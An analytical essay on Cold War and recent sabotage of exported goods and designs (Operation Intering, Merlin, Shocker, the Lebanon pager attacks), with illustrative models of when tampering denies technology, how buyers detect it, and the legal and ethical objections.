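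Dorfman believes that Intering and similar campaigns helped cause the failure of the Soviet attempt to build a chip industry, though he says he is no expert on that industry. Intering's contribution was probably small. The Soviet trade programme brought in thousands of chipmaking machines, and NDTV cites a CIA estimate that Moscow's spies illegally obtained Western technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the late 1970s. One supplier selling a few million dollars' worth of equipment could have ruined the work of particular plants without making the whole industry fail.

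### Who sent the sand?

According to Dorfman's article, the FBI intercepted $400,000 worth of computer hardware from Proquip, a San Jose firm, and shipped the buyer 6,000 pounds of sandbags instead. This is the most quoted detail of Intering.

The podcast Malicious Life credits other people with what sounds like the same trick. In its version, Gus Weiss had founded the American Tradecraft Society, an informal group of about 30 agents and analysts from across the government who met in Washington restaurants to plan how to stop Soviet technology theft. In 1982 they heard that the KGB was illegally buying parts for chipmaking machines and alerted Customs, which emptied the shipping container and refilled it with an equal weight of sand, about 6,000 pounds.

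Weiss's own story of the sandbags and the rude note, set in the 1970s, makes a third version.

The identical weight suggests that the FBI and Customs stories describe one shipment. The two accounts are compatible if Weiss's group supplied the tip, Customs officers opened the container and the FBI was already following the buyers. Veterans of each agency would then have remembered their own part. Weiss's version is harder to reconcile with the other two. It may describe an earlier shipment that gave somebody the idea, or the same shipment with a different date.

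If the sand left California in the 1970s, it cannot have been part of an operation that Smith started in the 1980s. The sand also doesn't fit Intering's method, which depended on faults that buyers could blame on bad luck. Buyers who received three tons of sand would know that someone had switched the goods. If the Austrian had sold the hardware, the FBI would have had no need to intercept it, and he would have had to persuade the Bulgarians that the American authorities had robbed them both. An agency that wanted to stop a smuggler and did not mind his finding out would have had less to lose by sending sand. The FBI may well have helped to stop the Proquip order, but the order may have belonged to a different smuggling ring. Proquip's sales records and the Customs file on the container, if they survive, would show who bought the hardware, when it was due to leave and which agency made the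 switch.

### The summons to Sofia

Pastor writes that the operation was at its height by 1983. Then Bulgarian intelligence stopped a shipment of altered components. According to Pastor, the Soviets demanded that the Austrian come to Sofia and explain, though the choice of city suggests that the Bulgarians were at least involved. Smith and his colleagues thought the demand was probably a trap. They closed the operation for the Austrian's safety and declared it a success.

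Mixing working and altered goods had succeeded for years, as far as the agents could tell, but it only postponed suspicion. Supplying working machines also could not solve the problem of how to answer a complaint. A real smuggler might have gone to Sofia after a faulty delivery, blamed the manufacturer and offered a replacement. The FBI could not risk sending a double agent to a communist capital where officers might arrest him, so the first serious complaint ended the operation. The Bulgarians would have learned a good deal from his failure to appear, and they still had whatever working equipment he had sold them.

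### Checking the agents' story

The published account relies on retired FBI agents' memories of events about 40 years earlier. Slashdot, NDTV and Pastor all retell Dorfman's article, so they do not independently confirm it. Smith, Kinane and Appel had good reason to remember the operation as a success. But their account is more credible because Dorfman spoke to more than one of them and they admitted unflattering doubts, including the fear that they had let too much through.

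The agents could describe only what they sent, however well they remembered it, and they have not published what share of the goods, by number or by value, went out intact. There is also no published Soviet damage assessment to show how many machines failed, how long the engineers took to find out why, and what they learned from the machines that worked.

The closest thing to a report from the buyers is Dorfman's anecdote that the communist officers who bought the forbidden technology received a literal parade in a Warsaw Pact capital. He presents this as proof of how thoroughly the FBI had fooled them. It may be, and officers honoured for a purchase would also have been slow to report that it did not work. But a government would have held the same parade if much of the equipment was good.

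Bulgarian and East German records could help decide between these readings. The security services' files might include the Austrian's orders, the technicians' reports on what he delivered and the inquiry that led to the summons. Factory records could show whether anyone installed the servo recorders or took them apart, and how well they ran. If a plant was still using one of his machines years later, the FBI had supplied it with working equipment. Repeated repairs and abandoned production runs would support the agents' account, unless similar machines from other suppliers had the same problems.

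## How much working equipment is too much

The FBI agents who ran Operation Intering feared that they had let too much good equipment through. Whether they had depends on what their customers could have bought elsewhere. In a Lux Capital interview with Zach Dorfman, Danny Crichton pointed out that if one device in four works, the buyer can throw away the three bad ones and keep the good one. Each working device then costs him four times as much. That hurts a buyer who had another source, but if he had none, the saboteur has given him a technology he would otherwise have gone without.

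### Counting what the buyer would have had anyway

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration with invented numbers, makes the condition exact. A false supplier takes orders for M units and alters a share s of them. Displacement, d, is the share of those M units that the buyer would otherwise have obtained in working order elsewhere. With the operation he gets M(1 − s) working units, and without it he would have had Md. His net gain is the difference:

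M(1 − s − d)

At a displacement of 0.4, a buyer who orders 1,000 units would otherwise have found 400 working units on his own. If the supplier alters three-quarters of the order, the buyer gets 250 working units, 150 fewer than he would have found himself. If the supplier alters half, he gets 500, or 100 more. The table gives his net gain for other values.

| Displacement | A quarter altered | Half altered | Three-quarters altered |
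|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (controls hold) | +750 | +500 | +250 |
| 0.4 | +350 | +100 | −150 |
| 0.9 (controls leak badly) | −150 | −400 | −650 |

Sabotage reduces the buyer's stock only when the altered share is larger than 1 − d. It is worthwhile where export controls leak, but where they hold, every working unit adds equipment the buyer could not have got elsewhere. This complicates Gus Weiss's view that sabotage adds to controls. A strict ban may well drive more buyers to a false supplier, but it also leaves them fewer other places to buy, so each working unit he delivers helps them more. A government that succeeds in tightening its controls should therefore deliver fewer working units through a sabotage operation, or close it.

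Displacement is clearly above zero for some goods. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that China had built "vast, barely disguised smuggling networks". *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, judges that AI chip smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Fortune (2026) reports a growing list of criminal cases.

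None of this gives a value for d. A buyer might order from every smuggler he can find and take whatever arrives. His order to the false supplier would then replace no other purchase, and displacement would be close to zero even though the controls leaked badly. Soviet ministries, which bought through several channels, may have behaved like this. To estimate d, an agency has to know which purchases the buyer gave up because he trusted the false supplier.

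The agency also has a motive to guess high, since a high figure justifies continuing the operation. Toshiba Machine reasoned similarly about its French competitors when it agreed to supply the Soviets.

### What a count of units leaves out

A cheated buyer can go back to the market. In the example with three-quarters altered, he passed over 400 sound units because he trusted the false supplier. If those units are still for sale when his purchases fail, he can buy them and have 650 working units, 250 more than if nobody had deceived him. The operation has then only delayed him until he replaces the bad goods. His loss is permanent only if the other suppliers have gone or his money has run out.

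Money matters most to a buyer with a fixed budget, who cannot replace the first thousand units after spending everything on them. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission could afford to replace most of what any one smuggler sold it.

Altered goods also benefit the buyer while they work. If each altered machine runs properly for a tenth of a sound machine's life, the 750 altered machines provide as much service as 75 sound ones, and the buyer's loss falls from 150 to 75. If they run for a fifth, the loss disappears. The altered chip-testing machine in Rotterdam worked for a few months, which was probably a small part of its useful life, but the same few months would be a larger part of the life of a chip model that will be obsolete in three years.

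However, a late failure can harm the buyer more than an early one, because by then he has built other work around the machine. The resulting delay may still be much shorter than the time the fault stayed hidden. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, went undetected for 17 months, but Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, estimate that it delayed Iran by about six months. Only about a fifth of the centrifuges were damaged, and the Iranians seem to have repaired them within two months.

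The formula also leaves out the value of intelligence. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, which the CIA approved for release in 1994, tells officers to weigh "net national advantage" and to remember that a double agent is a channel to the enemy that they have chosen to leave open. A government might reasonably accept a net gift of 100 machines in exchange for the names of 20 smugglers. It cannot measure the two in the same units, but it can at least know what it gave away. Begoum tells officers to keep precise records of any classified information they pass, including the dates and the agency that cleared it. Without a similar record for machines, nobody could work out afterwards what share had been sound.

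Finally, the formula assumes that the buyer can pick out the good units and use them. He often can't do this with information. *Gentlemen don’t read other gentlemen’s mail, yet again*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that if counterspies can produce misleading reports most of the time, spies are useless even when they are right, because their employer has no reason to believe one report over another. The argument applies better to stolen blueprints than to machines. A buyer can run a milling machine and measure the part it cuts, so a sound machine keeps much of its value even if it arrives with three bad ones. A fault that appears only later, however, leaves him unsure of every unit.

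### Paying for trust first

The supplier also has to decide when to send the working units. Economists who study reputation would expect him to send them first. Sobel (1985) writes in *A Theory of Credibility* that people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information or useful services, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual result of such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which then destroys the trust.

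Sending the sound shipments first is risky for a saboteur, because he supplies working equipment before he knows how long the operation will last. Suppose he plans ten shipments of 100 units, the first three sound and the other seven altered. If the plan runs to the end, 70 per cent of the units are altered and, with displacement at 0.4, the buyer ends up 100 units worse off. But if each altered shipment has only a 70 per cent chance of passing without the buyer breaking off, the chance that all seven get through is about 8 per cent. On average, about three altered shipments arrive before the buyer stops ordering, and the buyer finishes about 58 units ahead.

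In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the best time to use a secret means of attack depends on the stakes, on its stealth (the chance that it survives being used) and on its persistence (the chance that it survives a period of not being used). In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and persistence is 0.8. The attacker does best to wait for stakes of at least 3 if stealth is 0.1, but to attack every time if it is 0.8. They wrote about computer attacks but adapted the model from Axelrod's earlier work, *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, which also covered double agents. By the same reasoning, a false supplier should probably save a conspicuous fault for an important order, but not wait too long, since the buyer may drop or expose him while he is still sending only good machines.

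Such operations probably cannot last long in any case. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a double agent whom two rival agencies both coerce. In the model, the arrangement survives only while both agencies' beliefs about him stay within certain limits, and it eventually collapses as they learn more. Its expected duration falls exponentially as the number of rival agencies grows. The FBI's Austrian was a willing volunteer, so the model does not describe him exactly, but he had to satisfy Bulgarian, East German and Soviet customers.

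A saboteur can win trust while giving up less by handing over things the target already has. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB did this in 1987 to hide Aldrich Ames's betrayal of the CIA's Soviet sources. It sent an officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, to the CIA's Moscow station chief as a supposed traitor. Zhomov handed over surveillance photographs of the station chief and warned that the KGB was about to send false volunteers to the station. They appeared over the following months. The KGB lost little by this warning, since it was sending the volunteers itself. Zhomov also supplied an accurate list of the CIA sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with a false explanation of how it had caught them. The CIA already knew about those losses, so in the formula's terms this feed material had a displacement close to one.

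The equivalent in equipment is a machine the buyer could easily get elsewhere. But customers have little reason to prefer a smuggler who offers only common goods, and if he once delivers something rare, they will ask for more. Begoum warns officers against creating a demand in the other service that they can meet later only by giving away too much.

The officers who choose the feed have personal reasons to release too much or too little. Orleans writes that KGB officers feared punishment for disclosing too much, so they were reluctant to release the true material that a deception needs. The CIA seems to have erred the other way, since Time reported that it was so generous with real secrets during the Cold War that many KGB officers won big promotions. An officer whose career depends on keeping a double agent active may give little thought to what the other side does with the feed.

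### What the buyer can find by testing

Now consider the same order from the buyer's side. He takes n units at random from a large delivery and tests them. If a share s is altered, and his tests catch a share t of altered units, his chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − st)^n

If a quarter of the units are altered and the buyer tests 20, a perfect test gives him a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one altered unit. A test that catches only one altered unit in ten gives him a chance of about 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding one, he needs to test 11 units with the perfect test or 119 with the poor one. If he uses the poor test on 20 units from each of five similar deliveries, his chance rises to about 92 per cent.

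The formula treats each altered unit as a separate chance of discovery, which may be wrong. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) models a contest in which an attacker chooses what kind of hardware trojan, a malicious change hidden in a circuit, to insert, and a defender can test for only a limited number of kinds. Suppose there are ten kinds, the buyer can test for one, and every altered unit has the same kind. The chance of discovery is then about 10 per cent instead of 40, and testing more units barely raises it, because a test for the wrong kind will miss the change in every unit. A buyer in this position should test for more kinds of change before testing more units.

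He should also be wary of inferring too much from a supplier's early record. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) surveys several games of this kind. In one, by Das and colleagues, the defender first studies the attacker's habits, and the attacker can "play dumb" during that stage to mislead him.

A fault also doesn't prove sabotage, because goods that nobody has tampered with have faults too. Industrial buyers deal with this through acceptance sampling. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a plan sets the number of items to test and an acceptance number, which is the most faulty items the sample may contain for the buyer to accept the lot. The method was well established before Intering. *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a US Atomic Energy Commission standard for reactor work, defined both the purchaser's risk and the supplier's risk. These terms usually mean the risk of accepting a bad lot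 and the risk of having a good one rejected.

If 5 per cent of honest units fail inspection, and the buyer accepts any lot with no more than two failures in a sample of 20, he will accept about 92 per cent of honest lots. If detectable tampering raises the failure rate to 7.5 per cent, he will still accept about 81 per cent. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide to the curves that plot the chance of accepting a lot, warns that testers misjudge their risk when they ignore the size of the difference they are trying to detect. A plan that reliably rejects lots with 30 per cent faulty units may be almost useless for detecting a small increase in the failure rate.

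### Why large numbers expose tampering

Once the buyer puts the goods to use, he can check for tampering by counting failures across all the units. Suppose 5 per cent of sound units fail in their first year, and tampering adds one percentage point. Among 100 units, he sees about six failures instead of five. The standard deviation, which measures the usual chance variation, is about 2.2 failures, so he can't distinguish one extra failure from chance. Among 10,000 units, he expects 500 failures, with a standard deviation of about 22. If he counts 600, the total is more than four standard deviations above normal, and chance is no longer a credible explanation.

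To make this comparison, the buyer needs to know the normal failure rate, and somebody has to gather reports from everywhere the units are running. The calculation also assumes that units fail independently, but a rough voyage or one bad production batch can cause a hundred failures at once without any tampering. A buyer of second-hand or smuggled goods should expect more such clusters than the maker's ordinary customers. A large excess of failures is a reason to investigate, though he could still attribute it to the voyage.

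Small additions to the failure rate do little for denial anyway. With displacement at 0.4, the saboteur must alter more than 60 per cent of the order before the buyer loses anything. If all those units fail in the first year, even a buyer with 20 machines will notice, since about 12 will break down where he expected one. A saboteur can do net harm by altering a small share only where controls leak very badly, and then he removes only a small part of the buyer's supply. Late or subtle faults, like some of those in Intering, ease the conflict between doing harm and escaping notice, but they leave the buyer with some use of the goods. Buyers of AI chips, who run them by the thousand, can compare actual with expected failures more easily than a Soviet plant with a handful of machines could.

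### Samples, components and production machines

An engineer who wants to copy a device may need only one that works. If he orders ten and the supplier sabotages three-quarters of what it sells, he has about a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one working unit. Even if the supplier sabotages nine-tenths, the chance is about 65 per cent. Further working units add little after the first, so the number that get through is almost useless as a measure of the harm. Letting one through gives away little if the engineer can get a sample from another source, but it may reveal the whole design if he can't.

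An altered sample may also help the recipient. In the Lux Capital interview, Crichton imagined clever engineers who sense that a design is flawed and work out the correct version. A saboteur would have to change the design enough to prevent that while keeping it believable.

For goods used in quantity, such as chips for radars, the loss grows with the number of bad units, and the original formula fits best. It can still understate the damage when one bad part disables something larger. Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 chips, enough for 100 radars with ten chips each, and 5 per cent of the chips are altered to fail in service. If he could have found 800 sound chips elsewhere, the formula gives him a net gain of 150 chips. But a radar works only if all ten of its chips do, so only about 60 of the 100 radars will work, 20 fewer than he could have had with the 800 chips from elsewhere. If his technicians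 can trace and replace the bad chips, however, he can have 95 working radars, 15 more than with the chips from elsewhere.

For production machines, it makes more sense to count output than machines, because the benefit of a sound machine spreads as widely as the damage from a faulty one. Suppose a factory can make 10,000 good chips a year with each sound machine and 6,000 with each subtly altered one. A buyer who takes an altered machine loses 4,000 chips a year if he could have found a sound one elsewhere, but gains 6,000 if he had no other source. Now suppose a false supplier sends him ten machines, nine altered and one sound. By a count of sound machines, the order harms him if he could have found two elsewhere. But the ten together make 64,000 good chips a year, so he is worse off only if he could have found at least seven sound machines elsewhere.

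## The case against: help to the target and harm to bystanders

All these calculations depend on the saboteur being able to estimate how badly the altered goods will serve the buyer. Sceptics doubt that he can, especially when he is passing on a design. The buyer needs parts and a technician to repair a faulty machine, but may be able to correct a faulty design once he notices the error. Sceptics also object that altered goods can injure people who had no part in buying or stealing them.

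### What a skilled recipient can do with a flawed design

A false design has to convince experts, so most of it has to be right. It shows the recipient which approach the original designers chose, what materials they used and the order in which they worked. He keeps this information after he finds the flaw. The saboteur doesn't know what the recipient has already learned from his own failed experiments, or whether he has a second design to compare with the first.

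As an invented example, suppose a state would need 60 months to develop a device unaided and 24 months with a correct design, but a saboteur supplies a flawed one. If the state's engineers find and repair the flaw in six months, they finish in 30 months, which is 30 months sooner than they would have unaided. If they never find it and abandon the design after a wasted year, they finish in 72 months, which is 12 months later. On average, the sabotage therefore delays the programme only if the chance of repair is below about 29 per cent. If the flaw wasted 30 months instead of 12, that limit would rise to 50 per cent.

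Advocates can reply that the saboteur can first test the altered design on engineers who don't know it has been altered, and drop the plan if they get it to work too quickly. This is a sensible precaution, but the target's engineers may get a different result. They may have worse equipment than the test engineers, though they may also have a smuggled sample or a foreign adviser. A better reply is that a weapons programme needs much more than a design. A state with no nuclear material can't build a bomb from even a perfect design, but it may keep the design until it has the material.

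### Operation Merlin

James Risen's *State of War* attacked a CIA scheme called Operation Merlin. In Risen's account, the agency employed a Russian engineer who had worked on Soviet nuclear weapons before moving to the United States. It gave him plans for a firing set, the part of a bomb that detonates the explosives around the nuclear core. The design was Russian, but American specialists had added hidden flaws. The engineer was to pose as a scientist with secrets to sell and deliver the plans to Iran's mission in Vienna to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. We Are The Mighty, which summarises the book, dates the operation to February 2000.

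Risen writes that the Russian saw almost at once that something was wrong with the plans, and that his CIA handlers dismissed his concern. The Russian added a letter telling the Iranians that the design had problems and offering to help, and left the package at the mission. An Iranian official in Vienna soon changed his schedule and arranged to fly home, so Risen infers that the papers went to Tehran. Iran had other sources of nuclear know-how, including the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, so its scientists could have checked the plans against other material and kept what was sound. *CIA Mission* quotes Risen's judgment that Merlin "may have been one of the most reckless operations" in the agency's modern history.

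The government disputed Risen's account in court in January 2015, when it tried Jeffrey Sterling, the Russian's former case officer, on charges of leaking the operation to Risen. A writer for Common Dreams (2015) who attended the seven-day trial counted 23 witnesses from the CIA, in addition to former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. They described Merlin as an effort to send Iran down the wrong technical path. According to Middle East Eye's *'Operation Merlin'*, the CIA hoped that their testimony and a series of declassified cables would disprove Risen's claim that the Russian had immediately spotted a flaw. The jury convicted Sterling, who was sentenced to 42 months.

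The verdict does not settle who was right about Merlin, because the jury had to decide only whether Sterling had leaked secrets. Porter (2018) points out in *How 'Operation Merlin' Poisoned U.S. Intelligence on Iran* that the prosecution rested on the premise that the leak had harmed American security, so the government had good reason to present the operation as sound. Risen did not testify, and nobody cross-examined his sources. Much of the commentary on the trial comes from Sterling's supporters, who also had reason to present Merlin as a blunder. Cables from the time are probably better evidence than a source's later memory of what the Russian said when he first saw the plans, although the officers who wrote them had a stake in the operation.

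Even if the government is right on that point, it has answered only part of Risen's charge. Whether one engineer noticed a flaw at a meeting is weak evidence of what a team would find after months with the drawings. The Russian's letter is a separate problem if Risen describes it correctly, because the CIA was relying on a man with his own idea of how to win the Iranians' trust.

There is no public evidence that Iran used the plans. Common Dreams calls the operation botched but says there is no evidence that the Iranian government was deceived. Zach Dorfman told Lux Capital in an interview that the plans had "supercharged" Iran's programme and helped it to a breakthrough. He cited Risen's book, but Risen claimed only that the plans may have helped. Advocates can't show that Iranian engineers wasted even a month on the false design. The CIA gave away a largely genuine weapon design and, as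 far as outsiders can tell, never learned what it gained by doing so.

The CIA evidently did not think the idea had failed. According to Common Dreams, documents from the trial show that Merlin went on for years and that the agency considered extending it beyond Iran. Truthout reads one partly censored cable as a proposal to have the same Russian deliver bomb plans to Iraq. A second target would have added a risk, because two recipients of false plans can compare them.

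Merlin may also have made the inspectors' work harder. Bloomberg reported after the trial that the IAEA might have to reassess some of its evidence about Iran, because the case had shown the CIA putting weapon plans into Iranian hands. An inspector who finds a bomb drawing has to know whether the Iranians drew it, bought it or received it from an intelligence service that wanted them to have it. The United States could tell the inspectors privately which papers it had planted, but it would then have to trust an international body with the secret. Porter makes a broader accusation, that the CIA produced intelligence about an Iranian weapons programme to justify operations like Merlin. That is harder to establish than the claim that planted evidence can mislead people other than its target.

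### Operation Shocker

In the 1960s the FBI passed the Soviet Union a genuine formula for a nerve gas, believing that nobody could make a usable weapon from it. David Wise, a journalist who had long covered espionage, uncovered the case in *Cassidy's Run* (2000) and described it in an interview with C-SPAN.

In 1959 the FBI knew that Boris Polikarpov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, played volleyball on Thursday evenings at a YMCA near the White House. It sent Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant who was good at the game, to play there too and to sit on the steps afterwards in his uniform. Six months later Polikarpov asked him to dinner. A volunteer who walks into an embassy arouses suspicion, but the Soviets thought they had found Cassidy themselves. He pretended to spy for them for 21 years and handed over, by Wise's count, 45,000 pages. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved each document.

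From 1962 to 1969, Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the army developed nerve gases, and he saw the laboratory's papers. The Joint Chiefs agreed that he should give the Soviets the formula for GJ, an agent related to sarin. GJ was very deadly, but American chemists had found that it was unstable and would lose its strength inside a weapon. The planners hoped the Soviets would waste years and a great deal of money trying to make it work.

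Dorfman told Lux Capital, citing Wise's book, that the deception instead led Soviet chemists to Novichok, the group of nerve agents that Russia has since used against defectors. He was speaking from memory and got at least one part of the story wrong. He said that the Americans had altered the information too little, whereas Wise told C-SPAN that GJ was a real American invention with a real defect. Wise also discussed Novichok in that interview, including the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov's claim that it was ten times as powerful as anything the Americans had, but he did not say that it came from GJ.

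On present evidence, the link between GJ and Novichok is speculation. The timing makes it possible, since Soviet work on Novichok began in the early 1970s, soon after Cassidy left Edgewood. But the Soviet Union already had a large nerve gas programme with capable chemists, and the Novichok agents are chemically distinct from GJ's family. In these interviews, neither man mentions a Soviet document or chemist connecting GJ to Novichok. Laboratory records from Moscow could confirm the link if they showed that chemists started from the American formula.

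A more modest objection is easier to defend. If the deception worked as planned, Soviet money went to nerve gas laboratories, where it paid to train chemists and buy equipment that they could use on something better. The planners also had weak grounds for thinking the problem insoluble, since they knew only that their own chemists had not solved it. They needed to be much surer of themselves than someone sabotaging a computer chip, because a mistake of this kind with a nerve gas could have killed a great many people, while with a chip the saboteur loses some of his lead.

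Advocates might say that GJ was safer than the Merlin plans in one respect. The Merlin plans were an altered version of a sound design, so a recipient could hope to recover the original, but no working version of GJ existed for the Soviets to find. Advocates can also point out that the FBI used Cassidy to identify ten Soviet intelligence officers, a sleeper agent in New York, and a couple spying without diplomatic cover. (Two FBI agents died in 1977 when their plane crashed while they were following the couple.) However, Cassidy had won the Soviets' trust with other papers, and the FBI could probably have learned most of these names without giving away a nerve gas.

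Nobody outside the government can weigh the gains against the harm. When Wise asked for the army's file, the army told him it had no record of the case. It later admitted the file existed but refused to release it.

### Faulty parts in civilian hands

Any harm from Merlin and Shocker came from recipients learning too much. Altered equipment may also hurt people when the sabotage works. In the Lux Capital interview, Danny Crichton suggested that chips from Operation Intering might have gone into hospitals instead of missiles. The FBI agents had worried about civilian use at the time, but set the worry aside because they believed the buyers only wanted to take the equipment apart and copy it.

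That reasoning holds for a sample that never leaves an engineer's bench, but it is weaker for what the engineer makes afterwards. If he copies a hidden flaw into a Soviet design, every unit his factory makes will have it, and some may go to civilian users. The reasoning fails altogether for production machines that the buyers put to work. A hard drive made with one of the FBI's altered servo recorders could have ended up in any computer. The agents also hoped to cripple Soviet factories, which required the buyers to run the machines, so they could not also count on the buyers leaving them in pieces to keep bystanders safe.

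The danger to patients was probably still small, for reasons other than the one the agents gave. The operation sold only a few million dollars' worth of altered goods to an entire bloc, and Soviet military industries had first claim on scarce Western electronics, so the goods were unlikely to end up in a hospital. Neither reason would reassure a government planning to tamper with goods on a much larger scale, or with goods that civilians use every day.

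The harm to bystanders also depends on the kind of fault. A hospital machine that gives slightly wrong readings can lead a doctor to harm a patient without knowing it, while one that will not switch on is a nuisance. Slight inaccuracies also hide sabotage best, so the faults that keep an operation secret are likely to be the worst for bystanders.

Some operations were aimed at civilian industry from the start. Gus Weiss's list of Farewell targets includes chemical plants and a tractor factory. He mentions no injuries, but a defective plan for a chemical plant puts its workers, and perhaps people living nearby, at risk. These people had stolen nothing, so Thomas Reed's moral argument, that the Soviets suffered the consequences of their own theft, does not apply to them.

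Limiting sabotage to goods with a narrow military use, as advocates might propose, was easier when the buyer wanted torpedo parts. Dorfman's article, as quoted on Slashdot, says that Russia has reportedly imported refrigerators and washing machines to take out their microchips for military equipment. Anyone who wanted to sabotage that supply would have to tamper with household appliances, many of which would be used in ordinary homes.

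### The pagers and radios in Lebanon

The best-known recent case of altered goods is the attack on Hezbollah of 17 and 18 September 2024, when pagers and then hand-held radios exploded across Lebanon. By 19 September the explosions had killed at least 37 people and injured more than 3,000, according to TRT World's *War crimes committed in Lebanon pager, walkie-talkie attack* (2024). Former Mossad officers told CBS's 60 Minutes that December that Israel had begun selling Hezbollah the radios about ten years earlier, long before it sold the pagers.

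This was an attack rather than technology denial. Hezbollah got working pagers and radios, which Israel did not mind because the group could have bought such ordinary goods anywhere. In the earlier formula, displacement was close to one, so years of good service did Israel almost no harm. A state that wants to deny a rival advanced chips can't let them work for years. The case matters here because it shows what may happen to bystanders when a seller no longer knows where its goods are.

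The legal dispute mainly concerns Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices. Israel ratified the protocol in 2000, and Verdict's *Israel's Pager and Walkie-Talkie Strikes* (2024) explains that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The protocol bans only some booby-traps. Article 7(2) forbids the use of booby-traps or other devices that look like harmless portable objects and are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material".

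*Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (Giacomo, 2024) reports that Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group sees "a strong basis" for concluding that Israel broke this rule. The law professors Aurel Sari and Stefan Talmon argue that the rule does not cover these devices because they were made by modifying existing pagers. *Is it Cake?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) replies that this reading would defeat the treaty's purpose, since a state could avoid the ban by buying harmless objects and then modifying them.

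American practice gives some support to each side. When the United States joined the protocol, it declared that the article does not prohibit adapting other objects into booby-traps, even in advance. Just Security explains that the United States reads the ban as covering mass production but not traps that soldiers improvise in the field. Another Just Security article notes that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives exploding communications headsets from the Second World War as an example of a forbidden booby-trap. Thousands of pagers prepared to a single pattern look more like mass production than improvisation. If, as the New York Times reported within days, an Israeli front company had the pagers made, the argument that they were merely adapted objects is weaker still.

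Laurie Blank, a professor at Emory Law School, thinks the attack was "most likely lawful", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?* (2024). She says forces may use booby-traps in or near a military objective, and that Hezbollah's communications system can count as such an objective. She also doubts that this was a booby-trap if the pagers themselves were the target. Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* quotes the treaty definition, which requires a device that goes off unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. A pager that explodes on an outside signal may not fit that definition. But this argument is a limited defence against Finucane's charge, because Article 7(2) also covers "other devices", which the protocol defines to include some that an attacker sets off by remote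 control.

Even with a lawful weapon, the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Craig Martin of Washburn University said in the International Bar Association's *Lebanon device attacks* that he could not see how anyone had made that assessment in detail without knowing where each device was and who would be hurt. Defenders reply that Hezbollah bought the devices for its own members, so the explosions hit them more precisely than bombing their homes would have. *Was 'Operation Below the Belt' Legal?*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group that supports the operation, concludes that the operation complied with the law. But Hezbollah is also a political party that runs hospitals and other services, and belonging to it does not make someone a fighter.

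The Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* reaches no final judgment without more facts about the attack. That caution seems right for proportionality, which depends on what the Israeli planners knew and expected. The case under Article 7(2) depends more on how the devices were made than on the planners' intentions, and there the critics appear to have the stronger argument.

A chip that only miscalculates contains no explosive, so Article 7(2) does not apply to it. Martin's objection applies more easily, because a saboteur who ships faulty goods into a foreign supply chain also does not know who will be using them when they fail. In peacetime, he cannot appeal to the military advantage of a battle either.

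### What US law requires

American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. A 1991 law, passed after the Iran-Contra affair, requires the president to state in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must normally report it to the intelligence committees of both houses before it begins, though in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders. He can't authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

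The rules were looser when William Casey kept the Farewell plan from Congress, but a 1974 law already required the president to approve CIA operations abroad that went beyond gathering intelligence, and a 1980 law required notice to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Advocates of sabotage can fairly say that the present system would make it harder for a few enthusiasts to act alone. It also lets doubters inside the agencies take their concerns to Congress, as Sterling did in 2003 when he spoke to Senate intelligence committee staff about Merlin, three years before Risen's book came out.

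However, the 1991 rules exempt traditional counterintelligence. Lawyers might put an operation like Intering in that category because the FBI ran it partly to identify spies, even though the operation also sold damaged equipment to foreign factories. Whether selling the same altered machine requires the president's signature might therefore depend on what lawyers decide is the operation's main purpose.

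Covert action law barely addresses the firms that help. The president's written approval must state whether outsiders will take a significant part, but the government's own contractors don't count as outsiders. The rules don't require a firm to tell its shareholders or its other customers, and they don't specify who pays if an altered machine injures someone. A firm that alters a machine at the CIA's request may have to trust the agency to keep any secret promise to cover the harm, because the Supreme Court has held since *Totten v. United States*, an 1876 case about a Civil War spy's pay, that nobody can sue to enforce a secret contract for espionage.

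## Whether sabotage delayed nuclear and missile programmes

There is no public measure of the damage done by any of the operations described so far. Iran's uranium enrichment and the rocket programmes of Iran and North Korea offer better evidence, because outsiders have counted the centrifuges and watched the launches.

Iran's main enrichment plant in these years was at Natanz. Its centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of the isotope that fuels reactors and, at higher concentrations, bombs. Pipes linked the centrifuges in groups called cascades. IAEA inspectors monitored the plant by camera and reported how much low-enriched uranium it made, so successful sabotage ought to show up in their figures.

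### Pumps and power supplies

Centrifuges spin in a vacuum, so a bad pump can wreck many of them at once. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, told the journalist Eli Lake that American national laboratories had modified pumps either to bug them or to make them break down in use (reprinted on the blog Never Yet Melted, 2010).

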